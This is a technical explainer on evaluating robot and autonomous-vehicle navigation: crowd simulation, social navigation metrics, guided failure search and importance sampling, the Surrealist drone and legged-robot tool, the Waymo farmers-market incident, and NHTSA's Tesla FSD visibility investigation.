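Reciprocal avoidance works with velocities instead of forces. Each simulated person calculates the smallest change of velocity that would prevent a collision, makes half of it and assumes that the other person will make the other half. Suppose the delivery robot and a pedestrian are three seconds from a head-on collision and need to be 60 centimetres further apart sideways. Each moves 30 centimetres aside. If the pedestrian is looking at a phone and doesn't move, the robot has to make up the difference as it recalculates. Engineers use a popular version, ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), both to simulate people and to steer robots.

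The main weakness of these simulations is that the engineers decide how willing people are to yield. If everyone always makes room, a robot that drives straight at the three people on the pavement will get through every time. The test is especially likely to overstate the robot's performance when the robot and the crowd both use ORCA, because the robot's assumption about people is then true by design. If *A* is zero for the robot, people walk on as if it weren't there, and even a good planner has to retreat. Replaying recorded pedestrians has the same effect, since their paths can't change. *RESONATE* (Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to SocNavBench, a simulated benchmark that uses recorded trajectories.

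In real crowds, some people make room for a robot and others don't. If nine people in ten make room and a delivery robot meets 20 people on a trip, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of them won't. A simulation in which everyone yields leaves out these encounters, which would happen on most trips. *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) therefore mixes pedestrians who adapt to the robot with others who don't, and varies the proportions. Publishing a separate result for each proportion would show how much a planner depends on people's cooperation. Engineers can also check the simulator by comparing how far its pedestrians step aside with how far real people do in recordings of encounters with the same robot.

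*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino et al., 2023) reports the view of researchers at a 2022 symposium that simulation helps find problems but can't replace real-world tests. It also calls for test suites that explicitly cover erratic and uncooperative people.

### What to measure

Francis and colleagues say that a robot navigates socially if it reaches its goals without making things worse for those around it. They list eight principles: safety, comfort, legibility (making its intentions easy to understand), politeness, following social norms, understanding others, taking the initiative, and adjusting all of these to the context. For example, a hospital robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor can be less polite than usual.

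They consider surveys of the people involved arguably the best measure, but surveys are slow, expensive and hard to reproduce. Most benchmarks therefore rely on figures that a computer can calculate:

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Share of runs in which the robot hits a person | Near misses |
| Closest distance | Smallest gap between the robot's edge and a person's body | How long the gap stayed that small |
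| Intrusion into personal space | Share of the time within a set distance of a person | Whether the robot or the person moved closer |
| Time to goal | Average time of the successful runs | Failed runs |
| Time frozen | Seconds at almost zero speed before the goal | Whether it was right to wait |
| Disturbance to others | Extra time people need compared with the same walk without the robot | Discomfort that doesn't slow anyone down |

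Benchmarks define personal space differently. *SONG* (2026), a simulation platform, sets the limit at 0.5 metres. Trepella and colleagues use the zones of the anthropologist Edward Hall, in which intimate space ends at 0.45 metres and personal space at 1.2. Measures of how much a robot disturbs people are less common, although *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026) lists one benchmark that covers pedestrian disruption and one simulator that records how long people take to reach their goals.

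*SONG* and Trepella and colleagues both count time-outs but not how long a robot is frozen, so a robot can stand still for most of a run and be counted as successful. In a scenario from Trepella and colleagues where the robot had to overtake a person in a corridor, one planner averaged 50 seconds on its successful runs, against a limit of 60. The other seven planners averaged 10 to 21 seconds.

### The same planners, ranked three ways

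Trepella and colleagues ran 320 trials with a small wheeled robot and 30 volunteers at the Polytechnic University of Turin. They tested each of eight planners five times in each of eight scenarios. No scenario had more than three people, so none tested a crowd. The robot succeeded in 278 runs. It hit a person in 7 of the other runs, hit an object in 8 and ran out of time in 24.

In one scenario, two people crossed in front of the robot, one after the other. MPPI (model predictive path integral control) samples many possible paths and favours those with a low cost. DWA (the dynamic window approach) chooses among the speeds and turning rates that the robot can reach in the next moment. The planners marked "social" add a penalty based on the social-force model. The volunteers gave ratings from 1 to 5:

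| Planner | Time to goal | Average closest distance | Safety rating | Naturalness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI | 10.7 s | 0.80 m | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Social DWA | 22.6 s | 1.20 m | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| Social MPPI | 11.4 s | 1.00 m | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Plain MPPI was twice as fast as social DWA, but social DWA kept 50% more distance. A team's choice between them would therefore depend on whether it measured only time or only distance. The volunteers felt safer with social DWA but disliked its stuttering movement. Social MPPI looks like the best compromise, but with five runs per planner, none of the differences in this table was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

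The success rate can also be misleading. DWA with an extra cost around people reached its goal in all 40 of its runs, but in a room with three people, its average closest distance was only 0.23 metres, and the volunteers rated it 2.3 out of 5 overall. In the same room, a planner based purely on the social-force model had the shortest average time, but only because the average excluded the three runs in five that it failed.

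A robot can freeze with only one person nearby. When the robot had to turn into a narrow passage as someone came out, social DWA failed in four of five runs because it stopped halfway round the corner. Social MPPI succeeded every time, so social DWA was probably too cautious for the space.

The trials provide little evidence about degraded perception. A motion-capture system supplied the positions of the robot and the people to within millimetres, so nobody was hidden from the planner and it was unlikely that one person's track would be mistaken for another's. Engineers could repeat the scenarios with the robot's own sensors, then add rain or a failed camera as another factor. The volunteers were aged 20 to 40, and most had some familiarity with robots. Francis and colleagues warn that students and roboticists may respond differently from the public, and that people change their behaviour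 as they get used to a robot.

### What volunteers can't be asked to do

Testers can't ethically ask volunteers to stampede towards an exit, trip in front of a moving robot or send a child running into its path. In the Turin trials, even the "curious person", whose job was to block the robot, had instructions to stay about 50 centimetres away. That robot's top speed was 0.6 metres per second, less than half the delivery robot's.

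Safety precautions also limit what a trial can measure. In the cafeteria, the operator stopped the robot before a collision, so nobody knows how many of the unsafe runs would have ended in one. Some people might have stepped aside at the last moment. An operator who knew which planner was running might also have stopped the robot sooner with one planner than with another.

Each alternative to testing in a real crowd has limitations. A soft dummy can fall in front of a robot, but it can't react. Simulated people can panic, but if the model was fitted to calm walkers, its predictions of panic are largely guesswork. Recordings of real emergencies show how people move, though rarely around a robot. Volunteers wearing headsets could walk among virtual robots without risking a collision with one, but they might be less cautious than they would be around a real machine. For the most dangerous crowds,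 engineers therefore have to rely on large safety margins and on keeping the robot away.

### How a robotaxi got into a farmers market

On Sunday 20 September 2026, a driverless Waymo drove into the South Pearl Street Farmers Market in Denver while vendors were setting up. Denver7's *Waymo caught on video driving through South Pearl Farmers Market during setup* reports that the car moved very slowly while staff went ahead to warn people, and that nobody was hurt. The Daily Beast's *Vendors Stunned as Driverless Waymo Goes Rogue at Market* reports that the car stopped when it detected people nearby, and that an event coordinator said it had avoided all obstacles.

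The car did well on most of the measures above. It hit nobody, drove slowly and eventually got out. It might also have passed a crowd test that began with it already between the stalls, although it should never have been there.

Accounts of how the Waymo car got into the Denver farmers market differ in emphasis. The organisers told Denver7 that it drove around the barricades. The market's production director said that a "Road Closed" sign stood on one side of the street while the other side was open for vendors, and that the car followed a vendor through (Boston 25 News, *Driverless Waymo rolls through Denver farmers market*, 2026). Waymo said that the car was already heading for a destination on South Pearl Street when the set-up began. According to Denver7, a city transport official later told a council committee that the car had treated a moved closure sign as the edge of the road.

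These accounts are consistent. With the sign off to one side, the remaining gap could look like an ordinary, slightly narrower road, and the vehicle ahead was using it. The official also said that Waymo had since adjusted its closure timing, presumably the hours when its system treats the street as closed. That should help on market Sundays, but not when a market starts setting up early or when nobody has entered a street party in the system.

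A better test would start a few streets away, with the car's destination inside the closed area. Engineers could vary four things: whether the sign blocks the lane or stands to one side, whether another vehicle drives through first, whether the system has the correct closure times, and whether the closure begins before or after the car plans its route. That makes 16 combinations, few enough to run all of them in simulation and repeat the worst on a closed track with dummies. The car should pass only if it stays out of the market. If it gets in, testers should record how long staff need to get it out, a task one of the Denver vendors described as "hard to do".

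## Searching for failures nobody listed

A covering array combines only the conditions that engineers have listed, at the levels they have chosen. To search beyond that list, they can have a computer vary a simulated situation thousands of times and see which versions make the robot fail. The simplest method is to draw situations at random, each as often as the robot would meet it. This is unbiased but far too slow for finding rare failures.

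### The cost of random simulation

Suppose that a robot fails in a share *p* of its encounters. Count each simulated encounter as 1 if the robot fails and 0 if it doesn't. This number has an average of *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so the proportion of failures in *N* independent runs has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *N*. The square root of that is the standard error, and dividing it by *p* gives the relative error:

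relative error = √[(1 − *p*) ÷ (*pN*)]

To get a relative error of *δ*, engineers need *N* = (1 − *p*) ÷ (*pδ*²) runs. For a rare failure, 1 − *p* is almost exactly 1, which leaves the formula in *Rare Event Simulation* (2015):

*N* = 1 ÷ (*pδ*²)

With a failure probability of one in a million and a relative error of 10 per cent, *N* is 1 ÷ (0.000001 × 0.01), or 100 million runs. They would contain about 100 failures, a count that typically varies by about 10 either way, so the estimate would be within 10 per cent of the truth about two times in three. For 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need nearly four times as many runs.

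A detailed simulation of one drone flight can take several minutes, according to *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025). At three minutes each, 100 million flights would take 570 years on one computer or seven months on a thousand, and a software update could make the result obsolete.

### How a guided search works

A guided search uses each result to choose the next test:

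1. Choose the parameters of a situation, such as where an obstacle stands.
2. Simulate it.
3. Score how close the robot came to failure.
4. Use the scores so far to choose new parameters, and repeat until the time runs out.

The score makes the search faster than random simulation. If the delivery robot clears one pedestrian by 90 centimetres and another by 20, both runs pass, but conditions similar to the second run are a better place to look for a collision.

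A fairly simple example is Surrealist, a program that Sajad MazraehKhatiri developed for a doctorate at USI Lugano in Switzerland. MazraehKhatiri (2026), in *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, gives its score as

score = −(*S* + 2*m*)

where *m* is the smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle during the run, and *S* is the smallest total of its distances to all the obstacles at any one moment. The program tries moving an obstacle four metres one way and four metres the other, and keeps the layout with the higher score. If neither move helps, it halves the step. After more than five successful moves in the same direction, it doubles the step. It treats the obstacle's size and rotation in the same way.

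A search that only makes small improvements can get stuck at a fairly dangerous layout and miss a much worse one. An *evolutionary* search reduces this risk by working with a population of tests. It keeps those with the best scores, makes new ones by altering or combining them, and repeats. The convoy study used this method to find harmful combinations of GPS errors.

*Bayesian optimization* suits slow simulations with few parameters. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, then uses the model to predict a score for every untried test and the uncertainty of each prediction. Suppose the model predicts a smallest gap of 0.5 metres for one test, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.8 metres for another, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the errors are normally distributed, the first test has less than a one in a million chance of a collision and the second has about a 5 per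 cent chance. The second is the better test to run next, although its predicted gap is larger.

### Adaptive stress testing

The searches described so far fix the situation before the run begins. *Adaptive stress testing* instead chooses disturbances moment by moment, looking for the most probable sequence that ends in a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) treats this search as a reinforcement learning problem, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward.

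At each step, the program picks a disturbance, such as an error in a sensor reading or a change in a pedestrian's speed. The simulator applies it, lets the robot react, and reports how probable the disturbance was and whether the robot failed. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) writes the aim as

maximize *P*(*s*₀, *a*₀, …, *sₜ*, *aₜ*), subject to *sₜ* being in *E*

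where *s* stands for the state of the simulation at each step, *a* for the disturbance and *E* for the set of failures. The reward for each step is usually the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. Probabilities multiply and their logarithms add, so the sequence with the highest total reward is also the most probable. A run that ends without a failure incurs a penalty. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), this is the distance by which the run missed a failure, so near misses still guide the search.

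Suppose the delivery robot's estimates of a pedestrian's position have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Over five images, either a single error of 50 centimetres or five errors of 10 centimetres might lead to a collision. An error of *z* standard deviations adds −*z*²/2 to the logarithm of the sequence's probability, apart from a constant. The single large error therefore contributes −12.5 and the five small ones −2.5 in total. The small errors are *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely, so engineers would do well to fix the failure caused by small errors first.

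This ranking assumes the errors are independent from one image to the next. If a bent bracket causes them, they persist, and the probabilities are quite different.

Lee used the method to find the most likely near-collisions between aircraft fitted with a prototype collision-avoidance system. A second version of the method searches for situations where one system fails and another doesn't. This is useful after a software update because it looks directly for anything the updated system does worse than the old one.

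### Finding a failure and measuring its rate

A guided search can show that a robot can fail, but not how often it will. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks. People can easily mistake finding a failure for estimating its probability.

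In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) tested PX4-Avoidance, an open-source program that steers drones around obstacles. They counted a test as critical if the drone came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. About 10 per cent of their randomly generated tests were critical, compared with 42 per cent of those from a guided search, although the drone's software was the same. Neither figure measures how often drones come that close to obstacles in real flights, because neither set of obstacles represents the places where drones fly.

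Even random tests give a biased failure rate if engineers stop at the first failure. Suppose a robot fails in 1 per cent of random runs, and each team testing it stops at the first failure, on run *n*, and reports a rate of 1 ÷ *n*. The average of their reports would be about 4.7 per cent, because the few teams that see a failure on the first or second run report rates of 100 or 50 per cent.

*Importance sampling* makes it possible to test dangerous situations more often and still estimate a real rate. Engineers draw each situation *x* from a test distribution *q*(*x*) that favours danger, and weight each failure by how common the situation really is:

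estimated failure rate = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ *f*(*xᵢ*) × *r*(*xᵢ*) ÷ *q*(*xᵢ*)

Here *f* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and *r*(*x*) is the real probability of the situation. In this imaginary test of the delivery robot, a dummy steps out at varying distances and the camera feed is sometimes badly delayed:

| | Long camera delay | No long delay |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real encounters | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
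| Share of test runs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight | 0.0002 | About 2 |
| Collisions in 500 runs | 100 | 0 |

The robot collided in 10 per cent of the 1,000 runs, but the estimated collision rate is 100 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00002, or one in 50,000 encounters. The estimate's relative error is just under 10 per cent. Random simulation would need about five million runs to be as precise.

The estimate can be badly wrong if failures also happen in conditions that engineers test too little. A single collision without a delay would have added 2 ÷ 1,000 and raised the estimate from one in 50,000 to about one in 500. Engineers also need to know the real probabilities, which is hardest for failures nobody listed, because no one measures how often an unforeseen condition occurs.

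*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applies importance sampling to automated cars. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) builds up an estimate of where failures occur, finding individual failures along the way, and uses the same runs to calculate the most likely failure and the overall probability of failure.

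### From drones to a legged robot

Surrealist began as a tool for drones. Its first stage rebuilds a real flight in the simulator, so the search starts from something realistic. MazraehKhatiri used the log of a drone that had flown around a cargo container. Surrealist adjusted a simulated obstacle's size, position and rotation until the simulated path resembled the real one. Starting from two different guesses, it reduced the Fréchet distance (roughly the largest gap between the two paths) from 6.87 to 1.14 metres and from 2.25 to 1.05 metres.

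By a second measure of similarity, the remaining difference was about as small as the difference between repeated runs of the same simulation. But the program settled on a somewhat different obstacle in each of ten attempts. A matching path therefore doesn't prove that the simulator is accurate, because a misplaced obstacle could compensate for an error in the simulated drone.

In the second stage, the program searches for changes that make a safe flight dangerous. MazraehKhatiri started with a drone that passed 3.36 metres from a building-sized obstacle, and let the program add and move a second obstacle. The program needed an average of 37 layouts, each simulated ten times. In the final layouts, the drone crashed in 25 per cent of simulations and came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle in 84 per cent. The drone hesitated and took a different path each time, which MazraehKhatiri attributes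 to a hidden bug in the navigation software.

The Swiss company ANYbotics then adopted the tool for ANYmal, a four-legged robot that inspects industrial plants. Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, describe a pilot study with two experimental navigation programs, here called A and B. They started from five 10-metre walks past boxes, cylinders or walls. The search generated 429 tests against A, which the team also ran on B, and then 422 new tests against B:

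| Program | Tests generated against | Reached the goal | Safety stop | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 40.3% | 42.2% | 17.5% |
| B | A | 71.2% | 7.7% | 21.1% |
| B | B | 68.3% | 11.1% | 20.6% |

A safety stop means that a separate safety function halted the robot just before a collision. The last column covers the remaining runs, in which the robot presumably ran out of time. Program A had trouble with gaps narrower than 1.5 metres. It either steered the robot too close to an obstacle or kept it out of a gap that was wide enough.

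Khatiri and colleagues compare the first two rows. This comparison favours B because the search selected those tests to make A fail. It is fairer to compare each program on the tests selected to make it fail, and B still leads by 28 percentage points. But B's improvement came entirely from fewer safety stops. B was no less likely than A to end a run without reaching the goal or stopping for safety.

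ANYbotics then used the tool for six months on its current navigation software and four candidates for the next release. Those results are confidential, so the public evidence is a survey of eight of the company's engineers. All eight rated the tool effective at finding unknown failures and better than manual test design for hard-to-predict cases. Half found its tests harder than their usual manual tests. MazraehKhatiri reports that the tool became an essential check before release, and quotes an engineer who "would not release" new navigation algorithms without it. Only three of the eight had used the tool themselves, so the survey is better evidence that the company values the tool than of how many defects it found.

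The original set-up took more than four hours to run a suite of 400 tests. ANYbotics and MazraehKhatiri cut this to under ten minutes on one laptop with Isaac Gym, a simulator that uses a graphics processor to run hundreds of robots at once. Engineers can now test a navigation model as soon as they have trained it. They still need the slower simulator afterwards, because it is the only one of the two that runs the model as part of the robot's full software.

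The faster simulator also makes it practical to repeat each test many times. The company records the average collision rate and the share of tests with at least one collision. Rare failures that are hard to see in the average show up in the second figure, but that figure rises with the number of repeats. A test with a 5 per cent chance of collision has a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one in 10 runs and a 92 per cent chance in 50. Comparisons between software versions therefore need the same number of repeats.

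### Drone-testing competitions

Surrealist and its companion software are also the basis of the *UAV Testing Competition*, which the software-testing conference ICST runs jointly with a workshop called SBFT. Entrants write programs that generate test worlds by placing obstacles in the path of a simulated drone running PX4-Avoidance. The first two editions, in 2024 and 2025, attracted 11 programs. Their methods included evolutionary search, reinforcement learning and a large language model.

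One 2024 entry, WOGAN-UAV, used a generative neural network, which learns from layouts that have already caused trouble and produces similar ones. When Shrinah and colleagues recalculated the 2024 scores from the published results, WOGAN-UAV had the highest total of the original entries.

Shrinah and colleagues developed their own method and scored it by the competition's rules. They simulated 2,716 flights along a straight path past two boxes, and trained a neural network to predict how close the drone would come to the boxes, given their sizes, positions and rotations. For a new mission, they choose one straight stretch of the route, then rotate and shift it onto the training path, so the same network can screen tests for any mission. They run only the most promising tests in the full simulator.

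The 42 per cent hit rate comes from 375 critical tests in 900 simulations and excludes the 2,716 training flights, of which 265 were critical. Including them lowers the rate to 18 per cent (640 of 3,616), so the method is worthwhile only if engineers reuse the network often. The random tests also came from a simpler mission, with a single straight path.

The network was less accurate on new missions. Its typical error was 0.50 metres on flights like those it was trained on, but 1.35 and 1.46 metres on two missions that cross the obstacle area more than once. Those errors are almost as large as the 1.5-metre limit it was supposed to predict. The likely reason is that none of its training flights passed the same boxes twice.

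The 2026 rules reward generators for finding failures, varying the obstacles and varying the drone's flight paths. These are the results that Shrinah and colleagues calculated for one mission, with up to 20 scored tests per generator:

| Generator | Critical tests | Failure score | Variety of obstacles | Variety of flight paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent-UAV-Gen | 20 | 19.2 | 10.7 | 4.1 |
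| Surrealist | 17 | 18.3 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Shrinah and colleagues | 20 | 11.9 | 39.1 | 2.7 |
| TLQD | 7 | 6.7 | 9.8 | 23.3 |

Shrinah and colleagues' tests had by far the most varied obstacles, but their program selects tests using the competition's own formula for obstacle variety. The drone's flight paths in those tests were still very similar. TLQD found only seven critical tests, but the flight paths in them were far more varied. An engineer who wants to find and fix different defects may get more use from those seven than from 20 that all show the same defect.

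### Failures that mislead

A search can produce many copies of one failure because it keeps returning to whatever scored well. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes this as a general drawback of methods that look for individual failures. Testers can count the distinct defects by fixing one and rerunning every failed test. If the fix removes 19 of 20 failures, those 19 probably had the same cause.

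Some failures are unavoidable. The delivery robot needs 1.05 metres to stop from full speed, so a search that can place a pedestrian anywhere will soon put someone half a metre in front of it, and no software could prevent that collision. If a search pushes two boxes so close together that ANYmal can't fit through the gap, ANYmal is right not to enter. Engineers can screen out such cases by giving the robot perfect information about its surroundings and checking whether any safe path exists.

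The scoring function can also direct the search to the wrong failures. The competition calculates a test's score as

test score = 10 × points ÷ (number of obstacles² × flight time in minutes)

where a clearance under 0.25 metres earns 5 points and one between 0.25 and 1 metre earns 2. In a two-minute flight, hitting one of two obstacles scores 6.25, while passing a single obstacle at 0.9 metres scores 10. The rule favours simple tests, which are easier to diagnose, but it ranks a near miss above a crash.

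Scores based only on distance miss a different kind of failure, because they rate a robot that freezes three metres from an obstacle as safe. In a later study, MazraehKhatiri added a term that rewards layouts in which the drone's path varies between repeated runs. This directs the search towards hesitation and erratic flying as well as close approaches.

Finally, a search finds faults in the simulator as readily as faults in the robot. If the simulated lidar can't register thin poles that the real one would detect, the search will find collisions with poles. Synthetic weather can introduce similar errors. The ANYbotics engineers were mostly unworried about the difference between simulation and reality for navigation, but they said that the simulation lacked sensor noise and moving objects, and that obstacles in real plants are rarely as uniform as boxes and cylinders.

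### Do simulated failures happen on real robots?

Some simulated failures don't recur even in the same simulator, because small random differences change the drone's path. Under the 2024 rules, Shrinah and colleagues simulated 60 of their critical tests three more times each. Seven of those tests no longer counted as critical, because their average clearance was above the 1.5-metre limit.

ANYbotics' evidence about real robots is encouraging, but it consists of engineers' impressions rather than a count of replayed failures. One engineer said that the tool had produced tests reflecting "challenges observed later in the real world". Most respondents found it very valuable for deciding which physical tests to run first. Field tests of the released software also revealed two new types of failure that the company evidently had not anticipated, and the team then used Surrealist to recreate them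 in simulation.

Carruth and colleagues checked a simulator differently, by running the same obstacle-avoidance scenarios in simulation and on a real off-road vehicle, on both hard and soft soil. This comparison is necessary, but good agreement in ordinary scenarios doesn't guarantee that failures found by a search will recur on the real vehicle. The search targets extreme cases, which include those where the simulator is most likely to be wrong.

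Engineers could check the simulated failures directly by rebuilding a random sample of the failed layouts with foam blocks and running the real robot through each one several times. They should mix in some layouts that the robot passed in simulation, without telling the operators which are which. If the robot fails in 12 of 20 layouts from the failed group and 3 of 20 from the passed group, that is strong evidence that the layouts it failed in simulation are also harder in reality. If it fails in 12 of each, the simulated failures don't help identify dangerous layouts. Twenty layouts would still give only a rough estimate of how often simulated failures recur on the real robot. With 12 failures, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 36 to 81 per cent.

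## Judging what the robot does once it is degraded

Detection accuracy is a poor pass criterion for a whole robot. With mud on its lens, the delivery robot may detect only a quarter of the people in front of it, but it is still safe if it notices the mud and stops beside a wall. Even with a perfect detector, it may hit someone if it drives at its dry-weather speed in heavy rain.

A pass should therefore mean a safe response. The robot still has to finish the job inside its operational design domain (ODD) and reach a minimal risk condition only outside it, so it can't pass every test by stopping as soon as it rains. Testers can report the share of runs it completed inside the ODD and the share of safe responses outside it.

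### Five moments to time

A safe response has five stages, and testers can record the moment at which each one happens. Here is an imaginary run in which mud splashes the delivery robot's lens:

| Stage | What the tester records | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Mud hits the lens | 0 s |
| Detection | The software marks the camera as unreliable | 0.8 s |
| Decision | The planner chooses to pull over | 1.0 s |
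| Fallback | The robot starts to slow down and move aside | 1.2 s |
| Minimal risk condition | The robot stands beside the wall | 6.0 s |

At 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels 1.8 metres before it reacts. Detection accounts for two-thirds of that delay, so a faster planner would make little difference.

An outside tester can see the mud, the slowing and the stop, but needs the robot's logs to establish what it detected and decided. Without them, the tester cannot tell whether the robot recognised the mud or happened to brake for a phantom obstacle. Onset is also hard to time precisely when fog thickens over several minutes. Testers can define it as the moment a visibility meter's reading falls below the ODD's limit, but a careful robot may then react before onset.

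The run should continue after the robot stops. If rain washes off half the mud and the robot sets off at full speed, then stops again ten metres later, it has a problem that you can't see from the five times.

### A speed budget for poor visibility

Slowing down is often a better fallback than stopping, and testers can calculate how much slower is slow enough. At speed *v*, a robot needs *vt* + *v*²/2*a* to stop, where *t* is its delay and *a* its braking. Setting this equal to the distance *d* at which it detects an obstacle gives the highest safe speed:

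*v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*) − *at*

With 60 metres of visibility, a delay of one second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the highest speed that still allows a stop is √(36 + 720) − 6, or about 21.5 metres per second (77 km/h). A slower detector lowers it, and so does a wet road:

| Delay | Dry road, braking at 6 m/s² | Wet road, braking at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 86 km/h | 63 km/h |
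| 1 s | 77 km/h | 58 km/h |
| 2 s | 63 km/h | 50 km/h |
| 3 s | 52 km/h | 43 km/h |

The delay runs from when the obstacle comes within range until the brakes take effect. Fog can lengthen it, because a detector whose confidence fluctuates may need several more images to settle.

The 60 metres also has to be the distance at which this robot detects obstacles, which may be shorter than the visibility in a weather report. In the fog simulations by Panwar and colleagues, a lidar detected almost nothing beyond 36 metres when the visibility was 50 metres. With a one-second delay on a dry road, a robot could stop within 50 metres from 69 km/h, but within 36 metres from only 56 km/h.

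A robot that drives into a fog bank also takes time to notice the fog. Suppose a car enters at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and a stationary lorry appears 60 metres ahead. After the one-second delay before braking, 30 metres remain, and the car hits the lorry at about 84 km/h despite full braking. To stop in time, it must have slowed to 77 km/h before the lorry appears. If it takes two seconds to recognise the fog and then slows gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it travels about 170 metres before reaching that speed.

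### Tesla's degradation detection

The US road-safety regulator NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, recognises poor visibility too late or not at all. FSD steers and brakes using cameras alone. A human supervises it and has to take over when necessary, which requires them to notice the problem or receive a warning in time.

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It developed a degradation detection system for these cars, which is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. Tesla submitted its report of the crash on 27 June 2024 and started work on an update to the detection system the next day.

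NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation that October. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes, including the fatal one, in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. NHTSA estimated that 2,410,002 vehicles had the system. When it closed the preliminary evaluation on 18 March 2026, the count had risen to nine crashes, still with one death (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026).

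In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

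On the same day, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles equipped with FSD. It said the data raised concerns about both Tesla's original detection system and the updated version, and it added six more recent incidents to examine. The estimate is not a count of vehicles that failed, and NHTSA has not concluded that the vehicles have a defect.

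Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. This is weak support for the update. Tesla did not conclude that the update would have prevented those crashes, and even if it had prevented all three, the other six would still have happened. The comparison also favored the update, because Tesla began it after at least one of the crashes.

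The company made a bolder claim about glare in an April 2025 earnings call, saying that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation glare causes in its cameras. If this means using the sensor's raw readings, as the name suggests, it could preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards. But raw readings can't recover what a saturated pixel never recorded, and fixing glare wouldn't remove fog or dust. A fair test would compare the same car's detection distances towards a low sun with the feature on and off.

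NHTSA asked Tesla for such evidence on 2 July 2026. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) requests Tesla's tests of photon counting, a list of the hardware and software versions that use it, and an assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash. It also asks about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to the limits of a vision-only system. Tesla had until 12 August to reply. In October 2026, Digital Trends still described the investigation as under way, and its timeline of the case lists no resulting recall.

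The letter also asks whether several public statements match what the system can do, including a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". This kind of claim is a problem for testers. If a system has no stated lower limit on visibility, there is no agreed point at which it should warn the driver, so a late warning is hard to call a failure.

### A test record in the regulator's questions

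NHTSA's request is also a good template for a test record, because it breaks "too late" into four intervals. These are the intervals, with values for an imaginary car at 25 metres per second (90 km/h):

| Interval | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| The obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it | 1.2 s | 30 m |
| Recognition until the decision to stay engaged or disengage | 0.4 s | 10 m |
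| First detection until the alert to the driver | 0.6 s | 15 m |
| Alert until disengagement | 4.0 s | 100 m |

The second and third intervals both start when the system recognises the problem, so they overlap. The time from first obscurity to disengagement is 1.2 + 0.6 + 4.0 = 5.8 seconds. If the car holds its speed, it travels 145 metres in that time. With 60 metres of visibility, it could hit something long before the driver takes over. A long final interval gives the driver time to react, but it is only safe if the car slows down meanwhile. NHTSA therefore asks for details of any braking or steering at or before disengagement.

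The record should also include the runs in which the system never recognised the obscurity. These runs are the worst results, but an average leaves them out because they have no detection time. If a system detects fog after one second in eight runs and misses it completely in two, its average detection time is still one second. Testers should report the misses beside the average. NHTSA covers this by asking which conditions the system can't recognise at all.

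The request requires Tesla to report the greatest distances at which the system detects and classifies an object, and how accurately it measures relative speed, in clear, well-lit conditions, in fog, in smoke, and in glare or direct sunlight. Where a condition varies in severity, Tesla has to give physical values such as the visibility or the fog density. If no measurements exist, it has to explain how it expects performance to differ from that in clear conditions, and why.

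The distance at which a car detects an obstacle limits how fast it can safely drive. Suppose a car detects a stopped vehicle at 150 metres in clear air, 60 in fog, 40 in smoke and 25 in glare. With a one-second delay and dry-road braking, its highest safe speeds are 133, 77, 60 and 44 km/h respectively. A tester can then check whether the car slows to 44 km/h or less when it faces the sun.

A driverless robot needs a longer record because NHTSA's intervals end when the human takes over. Testers would have to add when the fallback started, how long the robot took to reach the minimal risk condition, where it ended up and how long it stayed there.

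### Missed degradation and false alarms

Lowering a degradation detector's alarm threshold makes it miss less fog but raise more false alarms in clear air. Most driving takes place in good conditions, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than real ones.

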